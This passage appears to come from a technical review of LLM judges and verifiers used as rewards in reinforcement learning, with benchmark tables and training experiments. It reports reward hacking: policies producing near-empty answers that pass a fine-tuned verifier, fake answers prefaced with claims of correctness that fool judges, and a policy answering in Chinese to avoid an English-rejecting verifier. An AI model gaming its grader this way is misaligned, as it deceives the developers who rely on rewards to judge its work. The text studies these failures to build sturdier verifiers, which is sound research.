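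The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum. When it accepted close answers on only one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. Rejecting correct answers did much less damage. A verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

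Using the accurate verifier every tenth step mostly restored normal progress in the runs that had levelled off. Preventing collapse required using it every second step.

### The order and size of quality gaps

Many judges give graded scores instead of a yes or no. Wang and colleagues, who developed RRC, say that such a reward should always be higher for a better response, and that the difference in reward should be proportional to the difference in quality.

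Random error is most likely to misrank responses that are close in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a score as the true quality plus a normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the group has eight rollouts, a response half a point better than the group's average gets a positive advantage 70% of the time, and a response a full point better does so 86% of the time. Averaging four independent scores for each response halves the standard deviation of the error, which would raise the 70% to 86%.

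The second property holds for GRPO only within a group. As in the earlier example of nearly tied scores, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny error into a large advantage.

### Whether judging is easier than generating

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one, and developers often give this as a reason to use a judge. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. For the earlier question about multiples of 7, however, checking an answer without a reference takes as much work as producing one.

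The claim also becomes less reliable as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without references rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even with a recall of 0.95, the slope a − b (recall minus false positive rate) would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest, which puts its recall on the hardest quarter at 0.51. If both weaknesses occurred together, the slope would be 0.51 − 0.83 = −0.32, and training would make the policy worse.

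A reference makes judging easier when it is correct and a match is simple to recognise. It helps less with proofs and open-ended tasks, where a good response may look nothing like the reference. Comparing short answers shouldn't become much harder as the policy grows more persuasive, especially if the judge sees only the final line. But Gupta and Joshi found little direct evidence on how the error rates of reference-guided judges change during training.

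### What the models leave out

Most of these formulas treat a and b as fixed, but both can change as the policy's responses shift in the way Pan and colleagues describe. Rad and colleagues' equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment if the rates change, but it can't predict how they will change.

The equation also treats each question separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all questions, so a trick that gets rewarded on hard questions can spread to ones the policy would otherwise have answered correctly. The formulas for a and b don't cover open-ended tasks.

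Gupta and Joshi found no theory of how exploitable errors develop under GRPO, which they consider the largest gap in the field. Conditional advantage helps explain which planted patterns cause collapse, but calculating it requires knowing the pattern in advance and having accurate labels for the responses that contain it.

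## Tests of judges on fixed sets of responses

To predict how well a judge will train a policy, a developer needs to know at least the judge's recall and false positive rate. The usual way to estimate them is to collect responses, label each as right or wrong, and count how often the judge agrees with the labels. For open-ended tasks, the labels record which response is better. The resulting static accuracy takes little compute to measure because it doesn't require training a policy.

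The labels come from people or a strong model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares 52 judge configurations with labels from Claude Opus 4.6 on answers to medical questions. Opus 4.6 matched its own labels only 95.5% of the time on the same test, so small differences between judges near that level mean little. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had 100% accuracy but abstained on 99.1% of the responses.

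### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 responses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of agreement. P_e is the share expected by chance if the judge and the labeller each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that rejects everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. On a common scale, reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". One study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, just below "substantial".

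In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the kappa between human graders was 0.801. The paper uses kappa as well as correlation because a judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores without matching them. For example, a judge that scored every response one point lower than people did would have a perfect correlation and no agreement.

Kappa can be low for rare labels even when raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests judges that look for misconduct by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types, despite high raw agreement. If a judge and a person each flag two of 100 cases, but not the same two, they agree on 96 cases and kappa is −0.02.

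On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, P_e is always 0.5, and kappa has a simple meaning:

κ = 2 × accuracy − 1 = recall − false positive rate

This is the slope a − b from the mathematics of noisy rewards. With a judge that is 75% accurate, a policy's expected reward rises only half as fast with the policy's accuracy as it would with a perfect judge.

### Short answers with a reference

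To build VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues took 8,000 questions with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 models answer each one. Llama-3.3-70B provisionally labelled the responses, and the researchers kept four per question, two labelled right and two labelled wrong. At least two people then labelled each of these responses, and another settled any disagreement. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. Numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and short texts each make up a quarter of the set.

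For VerifyBench-Hard, five language models judged responses from a new pool of about 1.45 million, and the researchers sampled cases where the models split three to two. After people labelled these too, 1,000 responses remained, of which 291 were correct.

The table includes the 7-billion-parameter judge that Su and colleagues trained and two verifiers from *CompassVerifier* (2025):

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
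|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Su and colleagues' judge | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

On the ordinary set, good general models score close to the maximum. Rule-based checkers do much worse, mainly because they handle some types of answer poorly. math-verify scored 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on short texts, where guessing would give 50%.

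The scores on the hard set are harder to interpret. A judge that rejected everything would get 70.9%, slightly more than Qwen3-235B's 70.6%. This probably explains why math-verify, which tends to reject what it can't match, does better on the hard set than on the ordinary one. The selection also lowers the scores of the five models used to choose the cases, because at most three of them can be right when they split three to two. Their average therefore can't be much above 60%, and it was 60.6%. Qwen3-32B was one of the five, while gpt-oss-120b and the trained verifiers were not, so part of the gap between Qwen3-32B and these other judges comes from how the researchers built the set.

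Almost every judge did worse on VerifyBench without the reference answer. The drops ranged from 5.6 to 19.0 points, and Qwen3-32B's slope fell from 0.92 to 0.58. Qwen3-1.7B dropped the most, from 81.1% to 62.1%, presumably because it could compare two answers but couldn't solve the problems itself. Llama-3.2-3B dropped the least, but it was not much better than guessing even with the reference. Even a reward model that scored 93.3% on the preference test RewardBench picked the correct response in only 63.5% of VerifyBench's pairs when it had no reference.

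### The newest verifiers

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared AutoVerifier with earlier systems on four sets of labelled responses. Two were the VerifyBench sets. The third, VerifierBench from *CompassVerifier*, has 2,817 responses in mathematics, science, knowledge and general reasoning. The fourth, SCI-VerifyBench from *SCI-Verifier* (2025), has 500 responses in each of five areas and includes answers rewritten in equivalent forms.

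| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | not reported | 90.3% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, benchmarks' own prompts | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
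| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

AutoVerifier leads the best earlier system by only 0.10 to 0.53 points, though Zhao and colleagues describe the margin as large. On every benchmark, the earlier system's score lies within AutoVerifier's 95% confidence interval. The evidence that its code rules help is better. Adding them to the same model and prompt raised accuracy by 0.55 to 3.12 points, and all four confidence intervals for the gain exclude zero. The rules matched the label on all 2,665 responses they decided.

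Without special training or rules, GPT-5.4-Mini came within about three points of the best score on each benchmark. Judges may have little left to gain on these tests. Of 80 remaining disagreements that Zhao and colleagues examined, 53 involved labelling problems or ambiguity. If those 80 are typical, nearly 5% of all the labels are doubtful, so even a faultless judge would score only about 95%.

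### Judging without a reference

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one acceptable response out of four. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, plus a set of questions with several correct answers. About 70% are unpublished prompts from real users, which are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

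Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to choose among four responses instead of two. A model that picks the better response in 95% of pairs would pick the best of four only 86% of the time if its errors were independent.

Among the models available in mid-2025, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Gemini did better than the scalar model in mathematics, however, scoring 89.8% to its 77.6%.

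The results are similar for long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains responses that average about 3,000 tokens. The best scalar model scored 74.9%, GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%. On mathematical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%, while most scalar models scored around 70%. The researchers also planted a single error at different places in a response. The accuracy of generative models depended on the error's position and the response's length, whereas scalar models performed well on longer responses.

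Models rather than people labelled the preferences for open-ended tasks. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response beat the other three. But when GPT-4o was tested as a judge and picked the best response directly, it agreed with these labels only 46.5% to 59.6% of the time, depending on the task. So the labels depend heavily on the grading procedure, and a low score may only mean that a judge used different criteria.

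Some generative judges often failed to produce a usable verdict at all. Huang and colleagues tested three that their developers had fine-tuned for judging:

| Judge | Unusable when scoring one response | Unusable when picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-32B | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 71.2% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 73.9% | 68.8% |

The researchers blame overfitting to pairwise comparison, which left the judges unable to follow instructions for another format. When general models scored responses one at a time, they often gave the chosen response and a rejected one the same score, which the benchmark counts as an error. A developer who needs pointwise scores for GRPO therefore can't rely on a judge's accuracy on pairs.

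Proofs are even harder to judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) credits a verifier for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also finds the error that experts found. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, meeting this standard on 55.8% of invalid proofs. gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate verifier in Yan and colleagues' tests on VerifyBench, met it on only 32.0%, although it judged more than 95% of valid proofs correctly. When only the verdict counted, the average score on invalid proofs was 12.3 points higher, so verifiers often rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason.

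In a more hopeful result, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to recent competition problems and then check their own steps. The models judged a higher share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper concludes that verifying tends to be easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a model that approved every step would get the same score on both, and one that had written mostly wrong steps could score higher on judging by rejecting them all.

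### Picking the best of several answers

In a best-of-N test, a model writes N responses to each prompt and the judge picks one. The result is the share of prompts for which the judge picks a correct response. This is closer to how training uses a judge, because both depend on which responses get the highest scores. The test doesn't update the model, though, so the responses stay fixed.

In such tests in 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the yes-or-no reward, used generative verifiers to raise the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, and the share on two word-manipulation tasks from 5% to 45.3%. But much of the gain in tests like these comes from having many responses to choose from, which also helps a scalar verifier. On abstract algebra questions, a single response was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the scalar verifier's pick out of 32 and 53.5% for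 the generative verifier's.

The generative verifier also wrote 32 critiques of each response, or 1,024 per question. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computation to write more answers. When answers are short, a program can then take a majority vote without a judge.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this comparison. With S solutions, V critiques per solution and critiques λ times as long as solutions, the cost is

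C = S(1 + λV)

In the main experiment, each critique took twice as much computation as a solution (λ = 2). A solution with 32 critiques therefore took 65 times as much as one without any, so four of them took about as much as a vote among 260 solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the accuracy of voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

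The same pattern appeared with other models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed four times the computation to match voting on a 2025 contest and 16 times to gain 2.5%. The verifier was most useful on hard problems. On a 2024 contest, it nearly doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times the computation. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain because the science test had only 64 questions, so a gain of 2.5% is less than two questions.

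A developer with a larger computation budget, C, should generate more solutions and more critiques of each, but increase the number of solutions faster. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the computation, the developer would therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

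### Combining a judge with a vote

Weighted voting combines a judge's scores with the vote by giving each answer the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it. This makes one badly misjudged solution much less likely to decide the result than in best-of-N, which picks the solution with the highest score. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and one ends in 15, with a score of 0.9. Best-of-N picks 15, while weighted voting picks 12 by 1.8 to 0.9.

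*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a scalar verifier of only 1.5 billion parameters. With 32 solutions per problem from the 2025 contest, best-of-N scored 60.8%, plain voting 66.6% and weighted voting 68.8%. The verifier added 2% to the compute used to write the solutions. A generative verifier that critiqued each solution once would have added about 155%.

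They report that combining a scalar verifier with voting beats generative verification by up to 15.3 points at the same budget. That lead came at 13.8 minutes per problem and fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. With two critiques per solution, the generative verifier did better once the budget exceeded 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than writing 32 solutions requires.

Weighting the votes doesn't always help either. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), plain voting among 25 solutions averaged 55.5% accuracy over five datasets, and weighted voting averaged 55.0% with almost the same compute. Weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 points on olympiad problems but lowered it by 4.2 points on another dataset.

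Comparisons with majority voting matter less for free-form answers, because a program can count how many solutions end in 12 but can't hold a vote among essays or proofs that are all worded differently. In a similar case from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 attempted each computer task five times and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one attempt. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always picking the best attempt would have given 92.1%, so the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

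### Responses written to please the judge

Sampling more responses gives a judge more chances to find a correct one, but also more chances to pick one that it overrates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which best-of-N got worse as N grew. If 1% of responses contained a flaw that earned the judge's top score, such a response would win 1% of the time with one sample, 15% with 16 and 72% with 128. A flaw this rare, like the empty pattern described earlier, would hardly change the judge's static accuracy.

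Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses much more extensively than best-of-N sampling does. Best-of-N can only choose among responses the model already writes, while reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring ones more common and then samples again. The responses in VerifyBench and RewardBench 2 come from models that were not optimized to score well with the judges under test. Accuracy on these fixed sets therefore describes, at best, how a judge performs at the start of training, and policies trained with some high-scoring judges have learned to exploit them.

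Accuracy on a fixed set of responses helps rule out bad judges. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several verifiers, and those that scored higher on VerifyBench produced larger gains in mathematics. The weakest sometimes made the policy worse. But these verifiers scored from 61% to 95% on VerifyBench, a much wider range than separates leading systems.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, but were much less useful for choosing between decent reward models for training. They used 17 scalar models to train policies with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. When the reward model and the policy came from the same family, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy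 from a different family.

A developer can make a fixed test more demanding by altering its prompts or responses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds typos or irrelevant details to prompts, or changes the format or language of responses, and measures how much a reward model's confidence in the better response falls. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops over all pairs. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.5, even if no verdict changes. This method can reveal weaknesses that accuracy doesn't show, but only those the developer thought to test for, and a policy in training can find others.

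## Training experiments that replace rules or scalar reward models with a judge

Tests on fixed responses can't show what a policy will learn from a judge. A more direct method is to train the same policy several times, changing only the grader, and compare the resulting models. The comparison depends on how the final test is marked. A program can check short known answers against an answer key, so a policy gains nothing on such questions from having learned to exploit its judge's errors. A language model used to mark the test may share the training judge's errors and preferences.

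### Rechecking the answers that rules reject

Before training any policy, Huang and colleagues measured how often rules make mistakes. Models of different strengths answered 4,000 questions from four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 responses. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people (κ = 0.93). On average, more than 99% of the responses that the rules accepted were correct, a measure called precision. Recall was lower, and it depended on both the checker and the questions. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it was as follows:

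| Rule-based checker | Average of four mathematics datasets | Skywork-OR1 (hardest of the four) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| math-verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The average recall of 86% given earlier is for VERL's checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can parse mathematical notation.

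Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. For math-verify, it averaged 92% on responses from two reasoning models and was higher on responses from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex questions, whose answers the rules often misjudge. A policy that improves during training could therefore miss out on reward for a growing share of its correct answers.

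They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, one of the four datasets. One run used math-verify alone. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecked every response that math-verify rejected. In a test on rejected responses, this small model recognised only half of the correct ones, and 30% of the responses it accepted were wrong. But math-verify rejected few correct answers to begin with, so the combination still raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

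The policy averaged 57.3% with the recheck and 55.0% without it on six mathematics benchmarks that have answer keys. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks, one of which is a contest with only 30 problems. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the small reasoning model on about 20,000 examples of verification that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. Its average recall on responses that math-verify had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. They also tried general-verifier, a fine-tuned model of the same size, which reached 86% recall and 90% precision. It came from General-Reasoner, a 2025 project by Ma, Liu and colleagues that extended RLVR beyond mathematics.

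The table shows how well policies scored after training with each verifier. For the first two datasets, the score is the average of the six mathematics benchmarks. For WebInstruct-Verified, it is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions.

| Grader during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
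| math-verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| With the small reasoning model | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| With the fine-tuned version of that model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| With general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning improved the small verifier's performance on the fixed test but made it worse for training. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell, because the policy had learned to produce near-empty or meaningless answers that could pass the verifier. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The table overstates this verifier's performance because it reports the best checkpoint, from before the collapse.

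Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this problem. General-verifier is also fine-tuned, and it beat rules on all three datasets with no sign of reward hacking, though its 3.6-point advantage on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven questions. Static accuracy was still a poor guide to training results. On DeepScaleR, the small model without fine-tuning did slightly better than general-verifier despite recognising far fewer correct answers.

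Another run used xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning. Throughout training, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The trained policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 20.4% for the best run in the table. Huang and colleagues recommend such verifiers because they produce no reasoning that a response could mislead.

Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing 471 questions with fake answers of 13 kinds. When the fake answers began with text such as a claim that an AI assistant knows the answer is correct, general-verifier wrongly accepted 22.1% of them and the fine-tuned small model 35.0%, but xVerify-3B accepted only 0.2%. A version of xVerify with half a billion parameters accepted none, so the 3B model's resistance isn't simply due to its size. The small reasoning model without fine-tuning accepted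 21.7%, yet no policy exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find its flaws. If so, a verifier that one policy fails to exploit may still be unsafe to use with a stronger one.

### Problems whose answers rules can't check

All these runs started with rules and used a model only to correct them, but Whitehouse and colleagues removed the rules altogether. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose final answers math-verify can't reliably check, such as a polynomial defined by repeated nesting. The judge was Qwen3-32B, further trained to grade the 1.7B policy's responses. They tested the trained policies on five mathematics competitions with answer keys, where Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.2% before this training.

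With reference answers, training with the judge raised the average to 43.2%, compared with 35.7% for training with math-verify. Without references, training with the judge gave 43.4%, compared with 36.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. In both comparisons, the policy trained with the judge scored higher on all five competitions. Training with a second scalar model, designed for mathematics, gave 36.1%, and training with a third made the policy worse (29.8%).

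The comparison with rules is one-sided, because the researchers chose problems that math-verify can't handle. It had almost no chance to reward a correct answer, so the policy barely improved. They also ran the experiment on 3,000 problems that math-verify can check:

| Grader | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, with references | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained judge, with references | 40.9% | 43.2% |
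| Scalar reward model | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained judge, without references | 41.2% | 43.4% |

On problems that suit the rules, the judge's lead is only one to two points. Most of its benefit came from making the other problems usable. A developer who already has enough questions with numerical answers would therefore gain much less from a judge than the full 7.5 points.

The policy was trained without a separate thinking stage, but the scores above were measured with one. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested it without that stage, the differences were far larger. The starting model scored 10.3%, the policy trained with rules on the hard-to-verify problems 12.3%, and the one trained with the scalar model 17.4%. Training with the judge raised the score to 28.3% with references and 31.3% without.

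Part of this success could be due to the judge's size, since it has 19 times as many parameters as the policy. But a judge can also help when it is no more capable than the policy. Qwen3-1.7B improved to 38.8% when it graded its own responses without references, a higher score than it reached with any of the three scalar models. An 8-billion-parameter policy that graded itself rose from 57.7% to 61.8%, while training with scalar models lowered its score to about 55%.

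Training with General-verifier also beat training with rules here, reaching 37.7%, though by a smaller margin than the other judges. A Llama-based policy trained with it scored 9.9%, below both training with rules (11.8%) and the starting model (10.3%). Its good results in Huang and colleagues' experiments may therefore depend on the Qwen policies they used, or on letting rules decide first.

### When a judge needs the reference

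Whitehouse and colleagues also measured how often their judges recognised correct and incorrect responses on a small validation set. In the table, "policy" means the average score on the five competitions after training with that judge on the hard-to-verify problems.

| Judge | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference | Policy without reference | Policy with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
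| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.6% | 70.6% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 87.1% | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 81.1% | 92.4% | 43.4% | 43.2% |

References made every judge at least 11 points more accurate but didn't improve the policies trained with the larger judges. This fits Rad and colleagues' argument that random errors mainly slow learning down. If the validation set was balanced, the trained judge's slope (recall minus false positive rate) was 0.62 without references and 0.85 with them, both high enough to learn from. A large judge can also solve many of the problems that a small policy is being trained to solve, but it would lose this advantage if the policy were equally capable.

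The smallest judge's result is harder to explain. Without references, the judge was only slightly better than guessing, but the policy trained with it still gained 3.6 points. Perhaps the judge rewarded something useful besides correct answers, such as more complete working.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence, because many of them depend on one competition, HMMT 2024. Without it, references add 0.7 points for the smallest judge instead of 1.9. Training the large judge adds only 0.3 points without references and 0.9 with them, even though training made the judge much more accurate. The judges' large leads over rules and scalar models remain about the same.

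The policy's score also depended on which model wrote the large judge's training responses. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge on responses from a Llama model or from Qwen3-8B instead of the policy's own, it became more accurate on responses like those, but the policy reached only 41.1% and 40.4%, below the 41.9% it reached using the same judge with no special training. This gives developers a reason to collect judge training data from the policy itself and to be careful with judges trained on other models' responses.

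### Exam questions with answers in prose

Competition problems have short answers, even if some are hard to check. Su and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B on free-form exam questions, 30,000 from each of the two datasets described earlier. They compared the two rules with two judges. One rule looks for the reference answer in the response, and the other measures word overlap. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the larger model's 160,000 verdicts.

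Both judges gave a verdict without reasoning, and the reward was either that verdict or a soft reward. On the multi-subject questions, where the starting model scored 15.0%, three reinforcement learning algorithms gave these results:

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: contains the reference | 24.2% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Rule: word overlap | 20.3% | 21.4% | 16.6% |
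| 72B judge, verdict | 26.6% | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| 72B judge, soft | 30.3% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| 7B judge, verdict | 27.3% | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| 7B judge, soft | 31.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |

Every judge beat both rules with every algorithm. The mathematics results were similar, at 61.3% to 63.0% with the 7B judge and 56.5% to 58.5% with the better rule. The 7B judge was as useful as its teacher, at about a tenth of the size. An ordinary 7B model used as the judge produced a mathematics score of 58.8%, hardly more than the rules, so the judge's training mattered.

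Soft rewards helped on multi-subject questions in four of the six comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. They did worse in the two with REINFORCE++, slightly in one and clearly in the other. On mathematics they made almost no difference. In *SNLP2026*, a set of slides on the paper's later conference version, Suzuki (2026) reports that soft rewards consistently did better in that version, which used GRPO instead of REINFORCE++. Suzuki also notes that only about 9.8% of the soft rewards on one mathematics training set fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest were nearly the same as verdicts, so any benefit has to come from the few doubtful cases or from small differences between confident ones.

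The gap between the judge and the rules grew with more training data. Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with RLOO and yes-or-no rewards:

| Training questions | Rules, mathematics | 7B judge, mathematics | Rules, multi-subject | 7B judge, multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

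With 60,000 questions, the rules were almost as good as the judge on mathematics, but with 100,000 they were far behind. On multi-subject questions they got steadily worse. One possible cause is that a rule that accepts any response containing the reference can reward a policy for listing several answers. If so, this is reward hacking, and a stricter rule might have prevented it.

### When the judge's teacher marks the test

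Su and colleagues scored all these policies with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had also been one of the training judges and had been used to train the other. If this model tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, a policy can learn to write such answers, and the test will count them as correct.

Some evidence suggests that this bias is limited. The 72B model's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 on multi-subject questions, and Suzuki reports a kappa of 0.857 between the 72B model and human graders. But agreement on ordinary responses doesn't rule out errors on responses from a policy trained for a long time against the same model or its student.

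Su and colleagues also trained policies on WebInstruct, a set of web questions that their judge hadn't seen in training. The policy trained with the judge scored 44.0%, compared with 33.9% for the one trained with rules. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, Huang and colleagues found a gain of only 3.6 points after training on a related dataset. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Su and colleagues used a cruder rule and tested on questions like those in training. Still, a test grader that favours the policy trained with the judge could account for part of their larger gain.

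The paper's most prominent result, reported in the conference version, is that a 7-billion-parameter policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 points. Su and colleagues call this a decisive win over a model ten times larger, but the smaller model had trained on thousands of questions from the same exams and the larger one hadn't. The comparison with a policy trained using rule-based rewards is fairer because both policies trained on the same questions. The conference version also reports good results on seven benchmarks unlike the training data, which is better evidence that the policy learned more than the style of the exams.

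Reference answers helped much more when used for grading than when used as text to imitate. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the mathematics references raised its score only from 43.4% to 45.7%. Most of these references give the answer with little of the reasoning needed to reach it.

### Judges and scalar models on open-ended tasks

For open-ended requests, the usual alternative to a judge is a scalar reward model. Many comparisons between the two are hard to interpret because the models learned from different data. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model and a scalar one on the same five preference datasets. The generative model read all of a prompt's responses together and wrote a score for each, while the scalar model scored them one at a time. They then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and GPT-4o graded the resulting policies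 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before training | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on instructions | 14.5 | 28.3 | 39.4 |

Training with the generative reward model scored higher than training with the scalar one from both starting points, by 5.8 and 11.1 points. Starting from the original model, however, it gained only 0.6 points over no training, so its lead there was almost entirely because training with the scalar model lowered the score.

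In Lu and colleagues' own method, a single model answers open-ended prompts, scores its own answers as a group, and keeps learning to rank responses from labelled preferences in the same training run, so it needs no separate judge. The method reached 44.8 and 42.4 from the two starting points. The model needed the labelled preferences to judge well. Without them, it scored only 62.4% on RewardBench, compared with about 85% for versions that had them.

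The generative model's advantage may come from comparing responses rather than from writing text. Whitehouse and colleagues' results also suggest this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 requests from real users, with the same model as judge. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 49.2% when the judge compared every pair of rollouts and 46.2% when it graded rollouts one at a time, compared with 47.2% when the Skywork scalar model provided the reward. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rates were 8.5% with pairwise comparison, 5.3% with individual grading and 6.0% with the scalar model.

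The result was different on creative writing, where the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 14.7%. The policy trained with Skywork scored only 8.4%, but one trained with a second scalar model scored 15.8%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded all of these tests, so the scores measure what other LLM judges prefer.

### References for open-ended instructions

A reference can help a judge compare two good essays, even though it can't settle which is better. 11 judges agreed with human preferences most often (79.1%) under RefEval, Shi and colleagues' prompt that explains how to use the reference. References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

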